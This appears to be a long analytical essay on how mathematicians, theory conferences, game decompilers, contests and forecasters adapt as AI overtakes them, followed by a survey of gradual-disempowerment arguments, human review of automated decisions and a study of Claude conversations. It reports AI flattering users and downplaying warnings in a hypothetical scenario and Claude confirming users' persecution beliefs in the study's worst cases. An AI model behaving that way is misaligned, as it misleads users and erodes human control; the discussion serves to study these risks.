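Months before the autumn proofs, David Bessis, a former mathematician who had founded an AI company, argued that theorems were never the real product of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the geometer William Thurston that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding". Bessis recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never writing out the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would do it, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. If mathematicians keep rewarding only whoever is first, a machine that proves thousands of theorems could remove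 that incentive on a much larger scale.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT say mathematics has four functions: discovering fundamental truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications and training people to think. They expect society to need mathematicians for all four. They argue that even if AI becomes better at choosing questions, the point of finding truths is still to expand what people know.

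Their case is strongest for culture and education, since a machine can't understand a proof on a student's behalf. It is weaker for applications, where only the result matters. Some of their other reasons, such as endowments that donors reserved for mathematics and how slowly universities change, explain why jobs may last for a while but not why anyone should create new ones.

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on choice. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), he objects that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, and he wants them to ask what they want to happen. Agency here means that a community sets its own standards. Mathematicians can keep it even if they prove nothing, as long as others care which mathematics they find interesting. A chess federation can set standards because players need it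 for titles. Mathematicians have less power to do so, because an AI company can choose its own problems and publish the answers.

Other mathematicians are less confident, or would miss something that none of these purposes replaces:

- Aaronson wrote after the September announcement that he no longer expected to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him, and describes an angry audience of about 150 at Berkeley two days later, when Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, said that students might graduate into a profession that no longer existed.
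- Two Fields medallists disagreed in front of a student reporter. Jacob Tsimerman doubted that the profession would survive in its present form, while Yu Deng expected AI to help mathematicians and not replace them, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.
- Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) dwells on the satisfaction of exploring the unknown with only one's mind. Its author feels both excitement and grief.
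- Daniel Litt described a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to employ human experts. Litt thinks it unlikely, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, but urged mathematicians to do something about it.

Aaronson's loss resembles Lee Sedol's. Both could continue their work, but they had valued producing something that nobody else could. A mathematician who mainly wanted to understand things has lost much less, and may learn more in 2027 than in any earlier year.

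### Negotiating with the companies

Mathematicians organised unusually quickly. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared in June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Etingof and Gerovitch note that it lists five values of mathematical research and argues that AI threatens all of them. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a statement by the IMA, a British professional body, also proposes practical steps, such as giving researchers access to lawyers when they negotiate with companies.

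In September, OpenAI approached several prominent mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group began with a protest statement by mathematicians, to which OpenAI was responding.

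The group consulted the community and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For companies that continue, it recommends that they:

1. publish the prompts, time and estimated cost behind each result;
2. say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve;
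3. provide computer-checkable proofs as far as possible;
4. write the papers in a form mathematicians can read;
5. help pay for people to understand the results, without deciding who gets the money.

OpenAI released its manuscripts a week later. About 45% came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Hart says the papers fell well short on readability. The group can only advise, but OpenAI had at least wanted mathematicians' approval.

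The fifth recommendation addresses who would pay for human understanding when it produces no new theorems. It would also make that understanding depend on the companies that made it scarce. AGMAI tries to limit this dependence by having existing nonprofits distribute the funds, but a company could still stop contributing once it no longer needed to do so for good publicity.

### Changing what earns a job

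Understanding is a fragile purpose for researchers if universities hire them for being first to a result. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire claims in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (Lemire, 2026) that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. If he is even roughly right, a thesis no longer shows that its author can do research.

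Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October to propose alternatives. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less credit for the first proof of a result, especially when AI can supply one with little effort, and more for good questions, clear explanations and maintaining shared libraries of checked proofs. It also recommends that committees value a person's independent proof even if a machine has produced an overlapping one, which would restore some of the credit that people lose when a machine proves a result first.

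Good explanations may be the next thing to become easy to produce. AGMAI notes that language models can easily improve the first draft of a machine's proof. A department that hires for written exposition in 2027 could face the same difficulty by 2029. Etingof and Gerovitch prefer to judge candidates in person, through means such as talks, discussion and oral examination, which test what someone understands without a machine's help.

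Students need to know soon which activities will count. Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, asks hiring committees to use this year's job advertisements to name the activities they value. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) also suggests that small journals and conferences change first because they can do so quickly. Waiting for everyone to agree would leave students preparing for criteria that committees may have dropped by the time those students apply.

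### Five papers and a video

Theoretical computer scientists study what computers can and cannot do efficiently, and prove their claims mathematically. They publish mainly at conferences. STOC, one of the two leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or more without new rules, and STOC now lists 1,665 submissions for that year.

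The 99 committee members voted for the new rules as experiments. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives their reasons: AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them, and authors who work this way can't answer questions at a conference where attendees come to learn from one another.

| Rule | What it tries to preserve | How it could fail |
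|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Time for the committee to discuss each paper | It doesn't limit the number of authors, and students of a busy adviser may compete for a place |
| Authors' names visible | People who stand behind their work, and reviewers without conflicts of interest | Reviewers may favour famous names |
| Submissions public | Finished papers, and freedom for reviewers to use AI without breaching confidentiality | Everyone can see which papers the conference turned down |
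| A 20–30 minute video by an author | Talks by people who understand what they present | An author can rehearse a talk without being able to answer questions |
| Disclosure of AI use by authors and reviewers | Reviewers' own judgement, and an honest record | It relies on honesty |

The limit evidently didn't keep the number of submissions down. If each paper needs three reviews, the average committee member would be responsible for about 50 reviews, compared with 24 for 800 papers, before outside reviewers take a share. The limit may still have prevented a larger increase, since submissions to another conference in the field grew by 66% this year and those to a large machine-learning conference tripled.

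Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member. Reviewers don't have to watch, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. That protects the conference as a meeting of people who understand their work. It could also exclude a correct and important result because its author is nervous or speaks little English. A ten-minute live conversation about each paper close to acceptance would be a better test and harder to rehearse for.

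In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The date presumably marks when a paper stopped being good evidence of its author's ability. But it favours people who already had papers by then, which a student who began a doctorate in September 2026 does not.

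Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in Europe, thinks judging people on three papers solves the hiring problem, and points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that British, German and Dutch evaluators already use such short lists. A short list removes the reward for producing papers in bulk. But a candidate could use AI for three excellent proofs as easily as for thirty, so evaluators still need the test of understanding to find out who had the ideas.

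FOCS, the other leading conference, is consulting its members before making any changes. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks which traditional goals should remain a priority: selecting the best work, spreading knowledge of it, informal contact or introducing young researchers to the field. The survey is open until 4 January 2027. The organisers warn respondents not to expect anonymity, which may discourage students from criticising people who could later hire them.

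### Rebuilding old video games

Hobbyists who decompile a game reconstruct readable source code from the finished program. In the strictest version, called matching decompilation, the new code must compile into exactly the same machine instructions as the original. A moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. The work suits AI well because a computer can check each attempt automatically.

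The website decomp.dev, launched in 2024, tracked these projects with progress bars that encouraged contributors. On 15 October 2026 its pseudonymous founder, Encounter, announced that it was closing. Encounter wrote that the progress bars had turned decompilation into a "hollow numbers game" (quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler, 2026). *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site has switched off its public index and accepts no new projects, but still tracks existing ones on their own pages.

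Encounter thinks AI can speed up the work considerably with human guidance and review. Rather than AI itself, Encounter blames people who copy an unfinished project, complete it with AI and release it without contributing to the original, and others who rush out a barely working version for modern computers while the volunteers are still reconstructing the code. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter explains that volunteers had wanted to learn how games they loved worked, and that a playable copy was never the only aim.

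People had different aims, however. Koebler lists players looking for glitches that would let them finish a game faster, people who wanted to modify games or run them on new machines, archivists, and others who just liked the challenge. Most of these people need the code, and AI gives it to them sooner. VGC describes the community as divided on whether AI is a step forward.

Chris, a programmer rebuilding the 1999 game *Snowboard Kids 2*, welcomed AI agents, and Simon Willison writes on his weblog that a newer Claude model greatly sped up the project. By the standard Willison quotes, a good match also has to look like something a developer of the time might plausibly have written. No automatic comparison can confirm that, so people who care about it still have to judge for themselves. But a project run by one person and several agents needs fewer volunteers, even when everyone behaves well.

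The dispute is therefore partly about manners, which rules can address. A project could publish its terms for AI contributions, require contributors to explain their code, and keep unfinished work private. Keeping it private would stop hostile copying but would also shut out newcomers, who used to join because everything was open.

### Contests with and without machines

Programming contests set problems with known answers, so nobody outside the contest needs the solutions. Organisers can therefore treat them much like chess and rank humans separately from machines. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, AI systems worked on the same problems under supervision but were not ranked with the students. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, and the best student team still became champion with eleven.

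Two months earlier, the Japanese company AtCoder had put an OpenAI model into a ten-hour exhibition alongside its human finalists. Przemysław Dębiak of Poland won and the model came second. A mixed event like this makes a good story while people can still win, but organisers will probably need a handicap soon afterwards, as Go did.

Online contests are harder to protect from AI cheating. Codeforces, where people compete from home, has banned using AI to solve problems since 2024, but allows it for translation and minor code completion. The annual puzzle series Advent of Code dropped its worldwide ranking in 2025. Its creator, Eric Wastl, cited stress and excessive competitiveness rather than AI, but the change also removed much of the reason to cheat. He advises people not to have AI solve the puzzles, comparing it to sending a friend to the gym in your place. The puzzles are still useful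 for practice because solving one trains a person equally well even if others have already solved it.

Forecasting contests have a different problem, because people do want the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has held tournaments for bots since 2024 and compares them with professional forecasters on the same questions. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. It was the first time an AI system had won, according to AFP (October 2026) in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the comparison with professionals, the professionals led the best bots by 20 points a question in spring 2025, but the two were statistically tied by the summer of 2026, as Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

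A forecasting contest that mixes humans and bots suits customers who want the best forecast. People who want to improve their own judgement also need a ranking they can climb, which organisers can provide by publishing a human-only table from the same event. Organisers can't easily stop entrants from copying a bot, though, because entrants forecast at home over weeks, like correspondence chess players.

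### Which purposes survived

| Community | What became cheap | What members can still do | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proofs | Understand, teach and choose questions | Universities, funders and AI companies |
| Theoretical computer science | Publishable papers | Meet to discuss work they understand | Conference and hiring committees |
| Game decompilation | Matching code and basic copies | Learn how old games work | Other people who use the code |
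| Programming contests | Correct answers | Compete with people and practise | Organisers and entrants |
| Forecasting | Good forecasts | Train their own judgement | Organisers, and entrants at home |

Contests lost least, because their organisers can separate people from machines without making the results worse for anyone else. The experience of games applies to them almost unchanged. In research, it applies only to understanding and enjoyment. Anyone can still study a proof, but a person needs a salary to spend years on it. Decompilers were unpaid, but they lost a common project that needed many people, which was also how they made friends and taught newcomers. Chess players still need opponents after machines surpass them, but people working on a shared project may no longer need collaborators.

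### Beginners without beginners' problems

A chess player can learn from a position that thousands of people have already solved, but a research problem has traditionally both trained the student and added something to the subject. AI threatens the second purpose. Harlev writes that many mathematicians now think AI can solve many small and medium-sized research problems, the kind an adviser gives a new student.

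OpenAI's model solved 9% of its 4,000 problems. Suppose each new generation of models solved the same share of the remaining problems, and companies released two generations a year. A problem chosen at the start of a four-year doctorate would have a 47% chance (0.91^8) of still being open at the end. The real figure depends on the field and could be much lower if models keep improving. Advisers who still use open problems could have students keep dated notes and present partial results to colleagues every few months, so that the department has evidence of a student's ability if a machine solves the problem first.

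Students can also prove known theorems without looking up the proof. Experiments on learning with AI suggest that it helps to attempt a problem before seeing the answer, so this may train students about as well as an open problem of similar difficulty. It is less exciting, though, and a four-year doctorate of exercises might attract few people. Departments could combine these exercises with explaining new machine proofs, as Moshkovitz did, but understanding a proof at the edge of a field usually requires expertise that beginners lack.

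Decompilation projects could set aside a few hundred short functions for newcomers and ask regular contributors not to run agents on them. Anyone could get the answers from a machine, but newcomers would still learn from the attempt and have an experienced person to review it. To see whether this works, a project can count how many first-time contributors return within three months.

A fall in the number of new mathematics students would not show that AI had put them off. Boston Review reports that cuts to American graduate programmes have reduced the number of mathematics PhDs by 200 this year. As with new Go professionals, the number of applicants is a better guide than the number of entrants, and departments can also ask people who turn down an offer what they chose instead. The Harvard group wants universities and funders to give priority to students and early-career mathematicians. Otherwise,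 mathematics could lose its next generation of experts even while older mathematicians enjoy the new proofs.

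## What carries over to economies and governments

A university can hire mathematicians to understand proofs only while taxpayers, donors and students fund it. Chess players live on money from sponsors, who sell to people with incomes. The Harris Tweed weavers needed Parliament to pass their Act. If people lost their influence over the wider society through gradual disempowerment, no club or guild could count on that society for support.

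### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, institutions have less reason to look after people, and votes and purchases also lose force.
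4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses spread. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that help it replace more of them.
6. If people lose enough influence in many places at once, they may be unable to win it back, or eventually even to secure food and shelter.

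The argument depends most on the second step. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep taxpayers healthy and educated, and one that needs soldiers has to consider that they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens and often answer to them less. Culture has had a similar limit. Ideas needed living people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out, but AI could keep such a movement going without them.

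Nobody has to plan any of this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how it could happen inside an office. Once software allocates resources quickly, human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, and managers have sensible reasons to cut it. According to *Human empowerment in an AI society*, competition does the most damage when competitors have no spare resources, because they can't afford to keep any value that costs them money.

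How fast this happens depends on how profitable it is to replace people. Suppose that firms run entirely by AI start with 10% of a market, and that firms run by people grow by 5% a year. If the AI-run firms grow by 8% a year, they will reach half the market in 78 years. If they grow by 25%, they will reach it in less than 13. These rates are invented. Nobody knows whether 8% or 25% is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement about the thesis is over that question.

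### The conditions that protected chess

Human chess survived Stockfish because spectators and players wanted people to play, federations controlled who could enter, a weak move harmed nobody outside the game, and nobody could become champion by openly ignoring the rule against engines. Other institutions meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Firm | Hospital | Army | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
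| People want a human in the role | For some services | For care, less for reading scans | Rarely for its own sake | Yes, voters want people to represent them |
| One body controls entry | No, rivals can start up | Partly, through licences | Only within its own country | Yes, through the constitution |
| Worse work costs outsiders little | Sometimes | No | No | No, though people disagree about what is worse |
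| Outsiders can't win by ignoring the rule | No | Partly | No | Within a country, but not between countries |

A firm usually has only its customers' preferences to rely on, but these can be enough to keep people in their jobs. In *What will be scarce?*, the Chicago economist Alex Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. But a firm that processes insurance claims is unlikely to find customers who will pay extra for human clerks.

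Armies are in the weakest position, because an enemy doesn't have to follow their rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may also decrease too subtly for people to notice before they have given up their authority, and calls for research on the judgements people still make better than AI. Armies can sometimes agree to limits. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections. But chemical weapons had limited military value against a prepared opponent, and deciding faster than an enemy may give an army a much larger advantage.

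Legislatures are most like chess federations, since a constitution can bar machines from holding seats. But members can still secretly use a machine to do their work, which chess players would call cheating. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. No parliament searches its members for phones the way chess tournaments search players. Members who adopt a machine's draft may feel that the law is theirs, as the Go students did about their games.

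Chess was also protected because the rest of the economy still needed people. Viewers had wages to spend, and a professional who quit could find other work. Chess therefore can't show what would happen if machines overtook people in most jobs within a few years.

### One rule in a league and a hospital

Suppose a chess league and a radiology department each ban machine help. The consequences of this human-only rule would depend heavily on who is harmed by mistakes.

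The league has 100 members, who play 1,000 games a season and make 4,000 serious mistakes that an engine would have avoided. The two players in each game still share one point, so whatever one loses by a mistake, the other gains. When a rival league that allows engines opens nearby, five members leave for it. Each paid €60 a year, so the ban on engines costs the league €300 a year.

The department reads 50,000 scans a year, of which 500 show a cancer. We assume radiologists working alone miss 15% of cancers, the machine alone misses 10%, and radiologists working with the machine miss 8%.

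| Who reads the scans | Cancers missed each year |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 75 |
| Machine alone | 50 |
| Radiologists with the machine | 40 |

The human-only rule therefore leaves 35 more patients with a missed cancer than teamwork would. It also costs the department €600,000 in the first year if the department charges €60 a scan and a fifth of its patients go to a hospital that uses the machine. If a fifth of the remaining patients leave in each of the next two years, the department will have about half its work left, so the rule won't even protect the radiologists' jobs.

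A national law could stop patients from leaving, but it would spread the errors nationwide. In a country that does ten million such scans a year, banning machine help would lead to 7,000 more missed cancers than letting doctors and machines work together. Chess federations have never had to defend a rule that does that much harm. Anicker's distinction between activities valued for human participation and those valued for results predicts this difference, and the example shows how large it can be.

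Requiring a radiologist to work with the machine is the best rule on these figures, but only as long as the radiologist improves the result. If a better machine missed 5% of cancers and the team still missed 8% because radiologists wrongly overruled it, the requirement would cause 15 more cancers to be missed each year.

The department can keep its radiologists' skills at little risk to patients by having them read 2,500 scans a year unaided before the machine and a colleague read them as usual. At five minutes a scan, this takes about 208 hours. Their skill matters because a hospital that can check its machine, or work without it, can still change its mind about relying on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. Survivors would be permanently disempowered only if they also had no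 realistic way to regain their influence.

### Will people still have work?

Several economists doubt that AI will end the need for people. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind gives three reasons for human work to continue even if machines do every useful task more productively than people. People may have a comparative advantage in some tasks, customers may prefer a person, and society may think that a person ought to make certain moral judgements.

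Comparative advantage is the least comforting of these. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give ten massages in an hour, while a person can write one report or give one massage. The machine gives up ten reports for every massage, and the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for people to give the massages. But if the machine costs €5 an hour to run, its massages cost 50 cents each. Unless customers prefer a human masseur, nobody will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. Susskind accepts that the argument doesn't show people could live on their wages.

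The preference for people is more promising. In Economic Innovation Group's *A Reason for Optimism in a New Age of Automation* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek discusses jobs that employers could have automated long ago but haven't, because customers like dealing with a person. Imas expects spending to move towards such work as AI makes other things cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2% do now. People eat more than they did then but spend a smaller share of their income on food, which leaves more for other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors.

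Rich households already spend more on services provided by people. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. People may also want things partly because others can't have them. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar fields.

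Philip Trammell, an economist whose essay Imas discusses, replied that rich people have bought more human performance than poor people have since the Dark Ages. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on performers, presumably because people keep inventing other things to buy. Comparing rich and poor people today therefore can't show what people will buy after another century of inventions. Imas concedes that labour's share of total income may fall and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies.

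Higher demand may also create few jobs. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2026) project that automation will raise wages in health care and education but add relatively few workers, because employment in these occupations responds little to pay. Current nurses and teachers would therefore benefit much more than office clerks who lose their jobs.

Even if work stayed plentiful, people would keep only part of their influence. Nurses can strike as long as patients want human nurses, but a personal chef may be well paid and still have nothing to withhold from a government that has automated its tax office and army.

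### Owners, voters and loyal machines

People could also stay in charge without working. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, also suggests redistribution to people who lose their jobs, and expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

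Defenders of the thesis reply that property and taxes both depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment has nothing else if the government takes that income away. Formal rights can also outlive real power. Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends the money. But this example supports the thesis less than it seems to, because Parliament fought and executed one king and replaced another, which is closer to a sudden takeover than to a gradual loss of power.

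Ownership is also very unequal. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so most people would depend on that tenth or on the state. Davidson agrees that the process could concentrate power to an extreme degree, but doubts that it would disempower everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, because those leaders would have truthful AI advisers and few people to coordinate with. Davidson guesses that people solving the technical problem of aligning AI and still all losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

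This matters a great deal for deciding which danger to work on first, but less to a teacher or radiologist, who would lose their influence either way.

The optimists' other hope is that AI will serve its users. Davidson thinks that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, and that handing decisions to AI could be very good because people are often selfish and incompetent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects a bad outcome even if AI does what its users and developers want, because people would voluntarily give it more and more power until it controlled most resources.

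It also matters whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may come to approve whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, it could help turn a republic into a dictatorship. A legislature can reduce the risk of dictatorship by having its own AI advisers that the executive can't instruct, but its members would then depend on those advisers instead.

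Davidson also tried to make the best case for the thesis and found it more convincing than expected. In Davidson's scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Their customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down uncomfortable warnings, so the companies invest less in honesty, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they already do. The scenario requires only that people like AI that is slightly bad for them, not that any machine seeks power. There is now some evidence on whether people like such AI.

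### What people already hand to chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

The researchers looked for three things that could lead people to act against their own values: false beliefs that the chatbot encouraged, moral judgements that users left to it, and personal decisions or actions that they left to it. A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the severity of these problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers relied on automated summaries to protect users' privacy.

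| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Severe potential for delegated moral judgements, or for delegated actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
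| The same in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or governments were persecuting them. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged and came back for more. Unlike the Go students, some of these users later realized that they had only felt in control. They regretted what they had done and said that the messages hadn't really been theirs.

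The rates are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would meet it on any sample in which fewer than 5% of conversations were severe. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the reported severe cases of false belief would be false alarms. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter missed about a tenth of relevant conversations, and most people who regret following a chatbot's advice presumably don't return to tell it.

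Rates per conversation also make the problem look smaller than it might be per person. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year. If severe cases occurred at random in 0.076% of conversations, that person would have about a 33% chance of at least one in a year. But the cases are probably concentrated among distressed users, which would mean that fewer people are affected, some of them repeatedly.

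Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. A company that trains its AI to win approval may therefore make such conversations more common. They did become more frequent in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the people who send feedback may have changed.

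The study can't show whether people are losing control of institutions, because it covers single conversations and doesn't count losing a skill or deferring to advice as disempowerment in itself. Evidence from workplaces is even thinner. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. A supervisor may have more influence than before or almost none, depending on whether they can stop the machine.

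### Would people push back?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues leaves out resistance. In Jedlička's reading, it describes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Voters who expect to lose their jobs may organise years before it happens, and countries may adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička therefore expects the fear of advanced AI to cause major upheavals, possibly before the technology itself does.

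Smaller communities have pushed back, with mixed results. Hollywood writers won limits on AI by striking, and mathematicians got OpenAI to consult them within weeks. The handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for decades and lost. The writers could withhold work that studios needed, and the mathematicians could withhold approval that OpenAI wanted. Buyers could get most of the weavers' work elsewhere, and the weavers had few votes.

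These cases support Jedlička's claim that people resist. They also fit Kulveit and colleagues' claim that resistance works when institutions still need something from the people resisting. If both are right, people can set terms more easily now than after AI has taken over most of their work.

Davidson instead concludes from the slow pace that it may be sensible to leave much of the work until the problem begins, when people will understand it much better and have powerful AI to help them. Waiting is reasonable for measures that people can adopt at any time, such as a tax on AI companies' profits, but risky for anything that depends on bargaining power or on skills that take years to rebuild. A hospital that has trained no radiologists for 15 years, for example, would need years to train new ones.

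### Deciding or only signing

Societies already reserve many public roles for people. Reserving a role for a person protects human agency only if that person can decide differently from the machine. To do so, they need independent information, enough time, the authority to refuse, and protection from punishment for refusing.

| Role | The person's real power | How it could become a signature |
|---|---|---|
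| Juror | Can acquit without giving a reason | Prosecutors and defendants settle almost every case before trial |
| Judge | Can reject a program's assessment | The judge adopts a machine's draft without checking the evidence |
| Elected representative | Can vote against any bill | Members vote on machine-written texts that nobody has read |
| Official who reviews automated decisions | Can overturn them | The office allows a minute for each case |
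| Military commander | Can refuse to authorise an attack | The system leaves a few seconds to approve a target |

Jurors have the most secure power, because nobody can make them explain an acquittal. They rarely use it, since only about 2% of defendants in American federal criminal cases go to trial. A country could leave its juries unchanged while AI influenced almost every conviction through lawyers' advice about plea bargains.

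Courts have begun to distinguish real decisions from nominal ones. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, but not to let it determine the sentence. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a lender can't avoid the law by having an employee pass the score along.

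Human approval can easily become a formality, as health insurance shows. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The wording of such a law might still allow 1.2-second reviews, which would defeat its purpose.

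People may defer to a machine even when they have time to think. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestions were right, but 46% when they were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can override them and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine. When a system identifies someone by their face or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately. Two reviewers help only if they form their opinions independently. If both see the machine's answer first, they may make the same mistake.

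Military commitments to human control are looser. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but it doesn't define what is appropriate. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gives a person a real choice only if warning systems leave enough time to decide and provide some evidence that AI hasn't already interpreted.

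In September 2025, Albania's government named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement. The president's decree made the prime minister responsible for creating and running it, so a person still held the legal power. In Albania and elsewhere, asking who can overrule whom is more informative than looking at titles.

A court or agency can measure this power by inserting, say, 50 wrong recommendations among a year's real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. A second official would correct any they miss. Reviewers who catch 40 are making decisions, while those who catch only five are mostly signing whatever the machine recommends. How often reviewers overrule the machine is a worse measure, because a careful reviewer will seldom overrule a machine that is nearly always right.

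Real review is expensive. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, the work takes 250,000 hours, or about 150 full-time officials. Governments that won't pay for this can fully review the decisions people appeal, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because people who don't understand a decision rarely appeal it.

Keeping a person in charge may also make decisions worse, as in the radiology example. Elected office is different, because voters disagree about which results they want. An AI could forecast the effects of a tax more accurately than any minister, but a forecast can't settle whether the country should accept higher prices in exchange for cleaner air. The case for keeping people in charge is therefore stronger in legislatures than in most hospitals, provided that legislators actually make such choices.

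### Slowing AI development

Reserved roles protect one position at a time, and rivals can bypass them. Proposals to slow AI development try to deal with those rivals directly. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

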